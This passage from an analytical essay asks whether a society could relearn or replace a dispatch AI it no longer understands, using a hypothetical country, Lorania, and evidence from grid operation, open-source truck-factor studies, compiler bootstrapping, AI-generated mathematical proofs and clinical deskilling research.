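Lorania could also replace its AI with a simpler system without first working out how the AI works. The engineers would need to understand the job, which is to match supply to demand without overloading any line. The physics of the grid has not changed, and dispatchers did the job with telephones and cost tables before they had computers. The basic method, called the merit order, is to switch on power stations from cheapest to most expensive until they meet demand. The hard part is deciding how much performance to give up in exchange for a simpler system.

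Suppose that on an ordinary evening Lorania needs 6,500 megawatts. The AI keeps only 500 megawatts of gas capacity spare, because if a power station fails it can make thousands of cold stores pause within a second. The engineers cannot reproduce that, so they adopt a cruder rule: gas plants that are already running must have enough spare capacity to cover the loss of the largest unit in the country, a 1,000-megawatt reactor. To meet it they have to run some older gas plants, which cannot go below half power. They also don't dare load the line from the windy north as heavily as the AI did, so they can use only half the wind. With invented but plausible prices, the evening looks like this, in megawatts:

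| Source and cost per megawatt-hour | Full capacity | AI dispatch | Plain dispatch, spare-capacity rule only | Plain dispatch, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, $0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hydro, $5 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Nuclear, $10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Newer gas, $60 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,750 | 2,000 |
| Older gas, $90 | 2,000 | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| Running cost per hour | | $147,500 | $155,000 | $192,500 |

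The spare-capacity rule adds about 5% to the running cost, and the two rules together add just over 30%. If every hour of the year were like this one, the plainer system would cost Lorania an extra $394 million a year, or about $39 for each of its ten million people. They would notice the increase on their bills, but the country could afford it.

A cold winter evening would be worse. If demand reached 8,500 megawatts, the AI could barely meet it from a total of 9,000. Under the plain rules, the grid company could not use 500 megawatts of wind and would have to keep another 1,000 spare, leaving 7,500. It would have to disconnect roughly one customer in eight at a time, in rotation, or pay factories to stop work. New gas turbines could cover the shortfall, but at $1,000 per kilowatt they would cost $1 billion, or $100 per person, and take years to build.

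Lorania could switch over gradually. The plain system could first run alongside the AI without controlling anything, while engineers compared the two sets of orders. Most differences would come from the AI's finer judgment about costs, but some would reveal jobs the AI had been doing that nobody had written down. For instance, if the plain system left the northern gas plant off on a mild evening when the AI ran it, the engineers would have to work out whether the plant had been holding up the voltage in that region. The comparison cannot show how the grid would respond to the plain system's orders, because nobody carries them out, so the next step would be to let the plain system control one region on a quiet Sunday, with crews standing by.

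This seems to be the optimists' best argument, because it does not require anyone to understand the AI. But it assumes that plain methods can still run the grid. Over twenty years the company may have closed the older gas plants to save money and come to rely on millions of car batteries that only the AI can coordinate. In that case the winter shortfall would affect far more than one customer in eight, and Lorania would have to rebuild part of the grid before it could replace the software.

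Electricity is also a favourable case, since engineers can state the purpose of dispatch briefly and simple methods for it predate the AI. Food logistics could be harder. If an AI predicted demand so well that shops kept only one day's stock and wholesalers sold their warehouses, clerks could immediately take over the ordering by hand, but they would have nowhere to store the food.

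## The case that no one ever understood such systems as a whole

Another reply to the pessimists is that no one ever understood the systems people depend on as a whole. No individual understands an entire power grid or economy, and Leonard Read's essay "I, Pencil" argues that no single person knows how to make even a pencil. If the comprehension threshold is the point at which no one understands the whole system, modern societies crossed it generations ago without disaster, and Lorania's ignorance of its dispatch AI is nothing new.

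Recent versions of this claim are common. Alexander (2016), in *The Rise of the Kluges*, lists the electrical grid and Toyota's software among the messes that nobody fully understands. RealClearBooks' *Technology is Too Complicated* (2016), an interview, quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis making a similar point. The older texts are more useful because they explain how such systems can work anyway.

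### Tin and pencils

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central board could plan an economy well, because the necessary knowledge exists only in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Much of it concerns particular times and places. A shipper, for example, may earn a living by knowing which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty, a detail that would be lost in national statistics.

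Hayek thought that prices let people act on knowledge they do not have. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. The price rises, so manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, and demand for the substitutes changes too. Hardly any of the people who adjust know why tin became scarce, and Hayek thought it very significant that they don't need to. He quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead's view that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. On this view, ignorance of the whole is normal in a large society and may even be a sign of progress.

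Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958) applied a similar idea to a single object. The essay, written as a pencil's autobiography, traces cedar from California and Oregon, graphite from Ceylon, clay from Mississippi, and rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies for the eraser. Read counts the loggers, the people who made their saws, and even the people who grew their coffee as contributors. He writes that none of the millions of people involved contributes more than a tiny bit of the know-how, and that nobody directs the whole process.

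Read and Hayek both wanted to show that an economy does not need a central director, but neither argued that it could do without people who know their own jobs. Read writes that neither the graphite miner nor the logger "can be dispensed with", and Hayek relies on a "man on the spot" who knows the local circumstances. If every graphite miner retired without training a successor, the price of graphite would rise. Pencil makers would then use less of it, and anyone who relearned mining would profit, but they would still need a source to learn from.

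The pencil example is therefore an objection only to a threshold defined by what one person can understand, and few pessimists define it that way. Christiano contrasted a world where most people trust that somebody knows how a warehouse works with one where nobody knows.

### Knowing through other people

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argues that a person can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence, provided they have good reason to believe that someone else has it. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 events involving a short-lived kind of particle. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number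 in the paper.

Hardwig reduces this kind of cooperation to a chain of five people, A to E. Before Lorania had its AI, an order to keep the northern gas plant ready on a mild evening could have come from such a chain:

- A, a line engineer, knows that one of the two power lines into the north is out for repair.
- B, a forecaster, knows that the wind will drop after nine o'clock.
- C, a planner, hears about the repair from A and knows that the other line cannot supply the north by itself.
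- D, a dispatcher, hears about the wind from B and the shortage of lines from C, and knows that together they mean the gas plant must be ready.
- E, the energy minister, knows only that D knows.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence. Hardwig concludes that either D and E know that the plant is needed without having the evidence themselves, or only the five of them together know it. Either way, a sound chain of authority has to end with people who have the evidence. If A retires and nobody else inspects the lines, the others are relying on a report that no one can vouch for. If C leaves, A still knows about the repair and B about the wind, but nobody puts the two together. And if the minister cannot find out who D is, she has no one to ask. Hardwig accepts that rational trust becomes impossible when people cannot identify the experts.

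Lorania's minister now trusts the AI, and nobody does the work of C or D.

### The threshold as a loss of coverage

Distributed understanding works only if every part of a system has someone who understands it, some people understand how the parts connect, and all of them can be found in time. The connections are easy to overlook. SFI Press' *Complexity* describes a blackout that cost around $10 billion and involved software, cables, overgrown trees and poor communication between utility companies. A programmer, a forester and a line engineer could each have understood their own part perfectly without foreseeing the blackout.

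The pessimists can therefore restate their threshold as a loss of coverage. A part of the system, or a connection between parts, is covered while at least one reachable person understands it rather than only knowing how to operate it. People may be able to fill a gap in coverage through experiments, records, or help from those who understand the neighbouring parts. The point of no return comes when so much coverage has been lost that the remaining people can no longer fill the gaps before a failure does serious harm.

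The pencil objection does not refute this version of the claim, because a society could manage for centuries with no one understanding the whole system and still cross the threshold within a few years of losing the people who understood its parts.

### How many experts are enough

Suppose a system has m parts, each with n experts, and each expert has a chance p of leaving without a replacement over the next ten years. If experts leave independently of one another, the chance that a given part loses all of them is p^n. The chance that it stays covered is 1 − p^n, and the chance that every part stays covered is

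(1 − p^n)^m

The average number of uncovered parts is m × p^n. For a grid with 1,000 parts, where each expert has a 30% chance of leaving, the results are:

| Experts per part | Average number of uncovered parts | Chance that every part stays covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | practically zero |
| 3 | 27 | practically zero |
| 5 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 94% |

Three experts per part are enough to make any single part safe, since it has a 97% chance of keeping at least one of them. But across 1,000 parts, about 27 would still lose all three.

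The table overstates how well even eight experts per part would protect the grid. If each part connects to five others, there are also 2,500 joins to cover, and having eight experts for each part and each join gives a 79% chance of full coverage. If the company can track down only four in five of the experts who remain, the chance that any given expert is unavailable rises from 30% to 44%. Even without counting the joins, this cuts the chance of covering every part from 94% to about 25%.

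A steady loss of experts can look harmless for years. If they keep leaving at the same rate, the average number of uncovered parts rises from 0.07 after the first decade to nearly 5 after the second and 35 after the third.

### When experts leave together

The formula's weakest assumption is that experts leave independently of one another. Experts on the same part often share an employer and a budget, and a new AI system could make all of them redundant in the same year. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a shock during the decade, and each expert has a 90% chance of leaving if it happens. To keep the overall average at 30%, each expert's chance of leaving without a shock must be about 23%.

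With eight experts per part, the chance of full coverage falls only from 94% to 89%, but the failures become much larger. When experts leave independently, a failure usually means one uncovered part, whereas in the shock about 430 of the 1,000 parts lose all their experts. Keeping the average number of uncovered parts in a shock below one would require 66 experts per part.

People who work on neighbouring parts can help someone relearn a single uncovered part, but when 430 parts are uncovered, many of those people have gone too. Experts with different employers, or a team paid to stay regardless, would protect Lorania better than a longer list of experts whom the same decision could remove. Automation is especially likely to cause this kind of loss because one product can replace an entire occupation.

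### Software projects that lost their experts

Open-source software provides a partial test because public records show who wrote each file. A project's "truck factor" is the number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble.

*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimates a project's truck factor, the number of developers it can lose before fewer than half its files have an author left. A program scores each developer's authorship of each file. Creating the file adds most to the score, each later change adds a little, and changes by other people reduce it. The program then removes the developer with the most files, and repeats this until it reaches the threshold. Of 133 popular projects, 34% had a truck factor of 1 and 31% had a truck factor of 2. Linux had the highest, at 57.

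Developers from 62 of the projects responded when asked whether losing those people would cause trouble. On 24 projects they agreed that it would, on six they partly agreed, and on 27 they disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. Two projects had already lost their only key developer and carried on, while a third was almost inactive. The measure also depends on what counts as a part. For Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, the truck factor fell from 250 to 2 when the researchers left out its thousands of installation recipes.

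Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, later studied what happens after such losses. Among 1,932 popular projects, 57% had a truck factor of 1 and 25% had a truck factor of 2. All the key developers had left 315 of the projects (16%). Of those, 128 (41%) recovered by attracting at least one new key developer. One new developer was enough in 86% of the recoveries, and 64% of the recoveries came within a year. In a survey of 33 of these new developers, the most common reason for stepping in was that they used the software themselves. The most common obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting access to the main copy of the code.

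This supports the optimists, because it shows that a single motivated person can often close a large gap. But the rescuers had the complete source code and could usually test a change without endangering anyone, and 59% of the abandoned projects still did not recover. Some of those projects may have been finished, although the researchers found only one among the 187 failures whose developers described it that way.

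The same figures suggest that developers tend to leave together. Projects with a truck factor of 1 made up 55% of the sample and 66% of the losses, so about one in five lost its only key developer. About 12% of the projects with two or more key developers lost them all. If developers left independently at the one-in-five rate, a project with two would lose both only about 4% of the time, and larger teams would disappear even less often. The comparison is rough, since a project's truck factor changes over time, but the gap is large. One big project, PointCloudLibrary, lost all six of its key developers. Five had stopped contributing by May 2014, and the last stopped in June 2015. The non-profit that had supported the project financially stopped updating its website in 2014, so the departures may have had a common cause.

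Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on 36,464 projects, including many less popular ones, and found much worse results. About 90% had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27% of those had recovered. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies counted departures. The 2019 study counted a developer as having left only if someone else was still contributing at least a year later, so it excluded projects that had stopped entirely. Nourry and colleagues appear to have counted anyone who contributed nothing for a year, which would include developers of small projects who had finished or lost interest. The 2019 study's 41% recovery rate is probably the better guide for software that people still wanted.

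### Authors who may not understand their own code

These studies assume that people who write code understand it, but AI makes that assumption less safe. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, measured how much code developers had copied from ChatGPT conversations that they linked to in their files. They then simulated similar copying in 24 prominent projects, crediting the AI with some of the lines in 10% to 50% of each developer's files. Most scenarios measurably changed the estimates of developers' expertise or the truck factor. Cury and Avelino assumed that people learn less from code they copy, and did not test what any developer knew.

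Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that no such adjustment can work. A developer who accepts a module from an AI is recorded as its author whether or not they studied the code, so a project with a high truck factor may contain parts that nobody understands. Wheeler calls the measure meaningless for AI-generated code. That seems too strong for teams that review such code carefully, and Wheeler offers no new data. Researchers could test the argument by measuring understanding directly, for example by asking developers to predict how a system will behave or to find where a change belongs. If Wheeler is right, teams that do badly on those tests should struggle to resolve failures even when their truck factor is high.

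A grid company could make the same mistake with its staff list. If only half of the eight experts listed for each part understood it, then after ten years an average of about eight parts, rather than 0.07, would have no one left who understood them.

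## Does relearning a system require the system itself?

The pessimists' third premise is that the tools, records and teachers people would need to relearn a system now work only through that system. This could mean three things. Lorania would have a tools problem if only the dispatch AI could read the grid's records. It would have a trust problem if engineers could ask the AI to explain itself but couldn't check the answer. And it would have a supply problem if relearning needed electricity, computers and networks that the AI kept running. Each problem needs a different remedy, so a country could solve one and still have another.

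Programmers have lived with the tools and trust problems for decades, because they build each new compiler with an older one.

### Why source code cannot vouch for a compiler

People write programs as source code, which other people can read. A compiler translates source code into an executable, the long string of numbers that a processor runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an existing compiler to build it.

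In 1974 the security researchers Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out that a hidden alteration to a compiler could remain in later versions even after an attacker deleted every trace of it from the source code. The altered compiler would add a weakness to certain other programs and add the alteration to any new compiler built with it. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. He had also altered a tool that programmers use to inspect executables, so that it hid the change. He described the attack in a 1984 lecture.

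Someone who reads a compiler's source code therefore learns what its authors wrote, which may not be what the computer runs. Rebuilding the compiler from source doesn't help if the suspect compiler is the only tool for doing it. In principle people could read the executable itself, but industrial compilers are too large and change too often for that. A Loranian engineer would be in a similar position if she asked the dispatch AI why it chose the northern gas plant, then checked the answer with a tutor that wasn't independent because it was built on the same model.

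### Checking one compiler with another

In 1998 Henry Spencer posted a short suggestion for catching such alterations. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, turned it into a full method, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tested it. The method has five steps:

1. The investigators collect the suspect executable, its source code, and the source code of its "parent", the compiler that supposedly built it. They also find a second compiler, from a different origin, that can translate the parent's source.
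2. They rebuild the suspect compiler in exactly the way its makers say they built it. If the result differs from the suspect, the investigators are missing some setting or library and have to find it before going on.
3. They translate the parent's source code with the second compiler. This gives them a new parent. Its executable will look very different from the old one, but it should behave in the same way.
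4. They use the new parent to translate the suspect compiler's source code.
5. They compare the result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

If the two are identical, the suspect executable matches its source code, because a program's output should depend on what its source code specifies and not on which compiler translated it. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers would almost certainly turn it into different executables, but both executables would print 4. The same reasoning applies to a compiler, whose output is another program. If the suspect contained a hidden alteration, the new copy would lack it and the comparison would fail. To avoid detection, an attacker would also have to corrupt the second compiler and any other that somebody might use for the test.

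Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small one that someone had deliberately corrupted.

The method needs surviving source code for both the suspect and its parent. The parent must also always produce the same output from the same input. The second compiler can be slow and can even contain malicious code, provided nothing in it affects this result. Wheeler found that the rebuilding step often fails because organisations do not record everything needed to repeat their own work. Lorania could have the same problem, since twenty years of retraining would have left many chances to lose a setting. Even a perfect match shows only that the executable and the source code correspond, so someone still has to read the source code to find out whether it is harmless.

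That last requirement makes the method hard to apply to a trained AI, which has no readable source code in this sense. The closest equivalent is the training data and the training recipe. If Loranian engineers followed the recipe and got an identical network, they would confirm where the network came from, but the copy would be no easier to read than the original. They could still use an independent second tool by training another dispatch model elsewhere and comparing its orders with the first one's. Agreement would be weaker evidence than a bit-for-bit match, since two models trained on the same records could share a mistake.

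### From 357 bytes to 22,000 packages

Wheeler's method assumes that people already have a second compiler they can rely on. The developers of Guix, a free operating system in the Linux family, wanted to depend on as little ready-made software as possible. Like others, they used to start from executables that included a compiler, a C library and basic command-line tools. According to the Guix manual's chapter *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, these came to about 250 megabytes and were "next to impossible" to inspect.

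By 2020 the developers had cut the collection down to a small program called Mes, some companion tools and an executable that directs the build. In 2023 they replaced the ready-made copies of Mes and its tools with a 357-byte program called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes, so the digits 58 become a single byte with that value. Its source code is its own bytes written as hexadecimal digits, with comments explaining what each byte does. Someone who spent a minute on each byte could check the whole program in six hours. At the same pace, someone working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 2,000 years to check 250 megabytes.

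Hex0 builds a slightly more convenient tool, which builds another, and several steps later the chain produces M2-Planet, which can compile simple C. M2-Planet builds Mes, which has a core of about 5,000 lines of code and includes a C compiler. Mes builds TinyCC, a small C compiler, which leads to an old version of GCC and then to newer ones. Guix announced in a blog post that more than 22,000 packages were now built up from the 357-byte hex0, which people had once thought impossible.

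The chain depends on old software surviving. Current tools are too complicated to build from such simple beginnings, so the developers needed old releases as intermediate steps, among them GCC 2.95.3. They also needed 31 patches for one version of TinyCC. Newer releases had added requirements that made some of the old routes unusable. GCC began to require a C++ compiler to build it in 2013, and the standard C library began to require Python in 2018. The RISC-V family of processors caused a worse problem, because the first version of GCC to support it already needed C++. A volunteer solved this by adding RISC-V support to an older version. Much of this practice had existed for the GNU tools in the early 1990s, and people had since forgotten it.

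Some of the circular dependency remains. Guix still uses a 25-megabyte executable to direct the first stages of building, and the developers had not yet worked out what to do about the Linux kernel. The chain also depends on a working processor. Even so, it is strong evidence that rebuilding a system that builds itself does not always require the system itself. The community working on this grew from two people to about a hundred in six years, which is still tiny compared with the number of people who rely on the software.

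The developers almost certainly did this work on ordinary computers full of the software they wanted to rebuild. That did no harm, because anyone can now inspect each step of the finished chain, regardless of how they found it. In Lorania, the dispatch AI could likewise help engineers write a simulator and a textbook that they could then test and use without it.

### Proofs that people checked before they understood them

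Mathematics in 2026 illustrates the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. Lean is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. A small core, the kernel, does the final checking, so people don't have to trust the person or program that wrote the proof, though they still need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

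In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture says, roughly, that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so its focusing is usually much weaker than at its peak. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*, reports that the proof arrived on 18 October and a Lean version was ready the next day. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary differential equation.

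People's understanding lagged behind the results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and explains that the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Another result released that day was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be true. According to Yang, the group studying the disproof includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the three people who proposed the hypothesis.

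Henry Yuen spent years on quantum parallel repetition, a problem in quantum information theory. In 2016 he proved a weaker theorem and left the stronger one open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), he discusses OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the stronger theorem. He presumes the proof is correct and thinks he might check the calculations in an afternoon, but he cannot see why anyone would have tried this approach, what else it might prove, or what it reveals about the subject. He writes that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding".

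Those gaps are practical as well as intellectual. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 results OpenAI published on 6 October could use those ideas to do all sorts of new things. If people can check a proof but not understand it, they learn only that the statement it proves is true.

Checking also has gaps. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 results. When they wrote, four days after the release, OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is a mathematical version of the compiler problem, since a proof can pass a flawless check even if its formal statement doesn't match the original problem.

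### What mathematicians did with the 9/4 proof

The matrix multiplication exponent shows how far outsiders can get. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, which takes about n^2.81 steps when applied repeatedly to larger grids. In general, a method that multiplies v-by-v grids with r multiplications gives an exponent of log r / log v. Decades of work had lowered the best exponent to about 2.371. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable.

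The 13-page proof was hard to use. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of techniques in the October results, notes that the proof is non-constructive, meaning it shows that fast algorithms exist without providing one. The survey also notes that the proof identifies no grid size at which the new method is faster.

Outside mathematicians soon changed that. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explained the proof on 22 October and extended it from the complex numbers to every number system that mathematicians call a field. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) followed on 27 October. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a self-contained proof on 30 October that also constructs the algorithm. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*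 (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave another account on 9 November.

Pass built on a trick in OpenAI's proof, and the start of it is within reach of school algebra. Suppose someone wants to multiply one polynomial, A, by three others: P₁, P₂ and P₃. They can do this with two multiplications, A(P₁ − zP₂) and A(P₂ − zP₃), by shifting the second result one place and adding:

A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) = AP₁ − z²AP₃

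The terms containing AP₂ cancel. If A is 3 + 2z and the other three are the numbers 1, 4 and 5, the sum is 3 + 2z − 15z² − 10z³. The first two terms are A times 1, and the last two are A times 5, shifted two places and with the sign reversed. Subtraction then recovers A times 4.

This saves nothing yet, because the combined inputs are longer than the originals. But with c multiplications instead of two, and c large enough, an empty gap opens between the two leftover products. The construction fits part of another product into the gap, so c multiplications give c + 2 useful results. Pass repeats this across many variables and can reach any exponent above

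(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which slightly beats the old record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The algorithm is still useless in practice because its fixed overhead is enormous.

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no recombination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4, and they worked out what a new ingredient would have to do to help. In about four weeks, people had met the definition of comprehension used for Lorania. They could explain the method, had rebuilt it in a simpler form, and could predict the effects of changing it.

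This case is favourable, though, because the proof was short and in a mature field that already had experts. On 24 November OpenAI proved the other half, that no method can do better than 9/4, in a 111-page paper that also draws on companion papers. Six days later, Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, had found no public assessment by a specialist, but that is too soon to mean much. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the paper also contained a solution to an old problem about how hard it is to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Two outside mathematicians noticed this, but apparently nobody at OpenAI had.

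Checking the proof went faster, with a result within eleven days. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, describes how the group rebuilt the Lean proof from its 592 modules and ran it through two checkers, one written in C++ and the other in Rust, which both accepted it. This is similar in approach to Wheeler's second compiler, but someone else still has to explain the proof.

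### Learning from a stronger system

Pass relied heavily on Codex, an OpenAI system, to study OpenAI's proof, explore possible constructions and write much of the text, though he describes the main ideas as his own. He therefore used one of the company's AI systems to understand the work of another, which looks like bootstrapping dependence. This did not harm the result, because a mathematician who distrusts Codex can check Pass's argument line by line. Pass acknowledges that he had not independently verified that the accompanying Lean code, produced by an AI prover called Aristotle, corresponds to the paper.

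Yuen had less luck when he spent about an hour asking ChatGPT why the proof of his old problem worked. He found it frustrating, partly because the answers mixed the jargon of several fields. The two specialists worked on different problems with different models, and two experiences don't give a success rate. Both could at least recognise a bad explanation, but a Loranian apprentice, with no dispatcher to ask, might not be able to.

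Chess offers a more controlled example. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They kept the concepts that seemed new to human play and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions.

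The study shows that experts can learn from a system that surpasses them, even when it cannot explain itself in words. Four players are too few to show how often this would work. They were also among the best in the world, so the result is weak evidence that a country without experts could do the same. The researchers also treated AlphaZero's own moves as the correct answers. That is reasonable in chess, where the program has proved its strength by winning games, but Lorania would need a similar test of its own system before it could mark its apprentices' work against that system's answers.

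Useful explanations can also contain errors. Predictions based on the AI-written descriptions of neurons mentioned earlier were wrong about one time in twenty. A dispatcher who learned a thousand such facts from an AI might therefore learn about fifty mistakes. That would be tolerable if she could find them by experimenting on a simulator that did not share the AI's errors. If the simulator was part of the AI, it could contain the same mistakes, and her experiments would not reveal them.

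### Restarting a dead grid

The supply problem is the most literal form of this circularity, and grid engineers have a standard solution to it. Most power stations need electricity to run pumps, fans and control equipment before they can start, and after a total blackout the grid can't supply it. Grid operators therefore keep some "black-start" stations that can start without outside power. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because a battery or a small diesel generator can supply enough power to open their gates, and the flowing water then drives the turbines.

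The operators use the first station to energise a power line and then connect a small group of customers, because generation and demand have to match from the beginning. They send power along the line to start a second station, connect more customers, and repeat the process. This creates separate live islands. Before joining two of them, the operators have to match their frequencies and voltages, since a bad connection could shut both down again. If a neighbouring country still has power, they can also start from the border and work inwards.

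Spain and Portugal used both approaches after the blackout of 28 April 2025. According to ENTSO-E's account of the recovery, the first line from France was live at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the connection from Morocco at 13:04. Portugal had no live neighbour, and its two black-start stations did not start until 16:11 and 17:26. The first line between Spain and Portugal was restored at 18:36. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 the next day, and Spain's at about 04:00.

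The operators did this months before anyone could fully explain the collapse. They could do so because they had prepared, with stations that could start alone, plans for using them, and crews who knew what to do. They also had neighbours with working grids, which they would not have in a worldwide failure.

Lorania might be unable to restart its grid if the restart depended on a dispatch AI that itself needed grid power. Diesel generators at the AI's data centre would solve this for as long as the fuel lasted, provided the network connecting it to the power stations also had backup power. A similar problem could develop more slowly with chips. If the AI managed the factories that made its own replacement parts, a stock of spares might give the country several years to find another source, whereas the fuel might last only a few days.

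### When the circle matters, and how to find out

Needing a system to relearn how it works is harmless when the system is running and its help leaves people with something they can check and use without the system. The Guix chain and Pass's proof meet these conditions. An AI tutor in Lorania would also meet them if its graduates could test what they had learned against the physical grid.

The older tools needed to relearn a system may no longer exist, in addition to the risks that the system has failed or that nobody can independently check what it teaches. Guix's developers could go back to a compiler from an earlier era because someone had kept a copy. A country that deleted its last pre-AI dispatch software to save storage space would have no earlier software to go back to.

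Lorania could test its position with an annual exercise. The grid company would put a team of engineers in a building with no connection to the AI or the mains, and give them only the records, tools and generators the country would have after a failure. An outside group would give them a copy of the dispatch system with several deliberate faults. The team would have to find and repair the faults, then predict how the repaired system would behave on unfamiliar days. The outside group would then run the system and compare the results with the predictions. Engineers who had learned everything they knew from the AI could take part, since the exercise tests what they can do without it.

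Lorania would have a tools problem if the engineers could not open the records, a trust problem if they made confident predictions that turned out wrong, and a supply problem if the generators ran out of fuel before they finished. How long the team took would matter as much as whether it succeeded. If it took nine days, but hospitals had fuel for only three and nobody could run even a reduced grid by hand in the meantime, people could relearn the system in principle, but too late to help the patients. A good result would be less conclusive than a bad one, because the outside group can only plant faults that somebody has thought of.

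## How skills fade and return when machines do the work

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that automation wears away the skills people need to supervise it. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators' skills and awareness decline, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. A Loranian dispatcher might go years without making a decision, then have to take over on an evening that is too difficult for the AI to handle.

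This bears directly on the pessimists' fourth premise, that the human experts are gone. But Bainbridge's irony concerns people who once had a skill, whereas a trainee who works with the machine from the start may never acquire it. There are few workplace studies of how quickly people can relearn a lost skill.

### Doctors without their AI

The best-known recent evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Computer-aided detection is AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

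Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. In the later period, the endoscopists used AI for some examinations and not others. According to a summary by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

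The study was observational, meaning nobody randomly assigned doctors to AI exposure. Anything else that changed between the two periods could explain part of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, the mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. But one known difference should have raised the rate slightly, because the later group included more men (45% against 38%), and men were more likely to have adenomas.

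The researchers, quoted by The Hospitalist, were surprised that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even very skilled doctors are vulnerable. But chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three.

Other studies have not found the same decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running total of the doctors' results to see whether their performance improved or declined. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with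 low rates showed no significant change. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they used AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained without AI afterwards. The rate for the six experienced doctors barely changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

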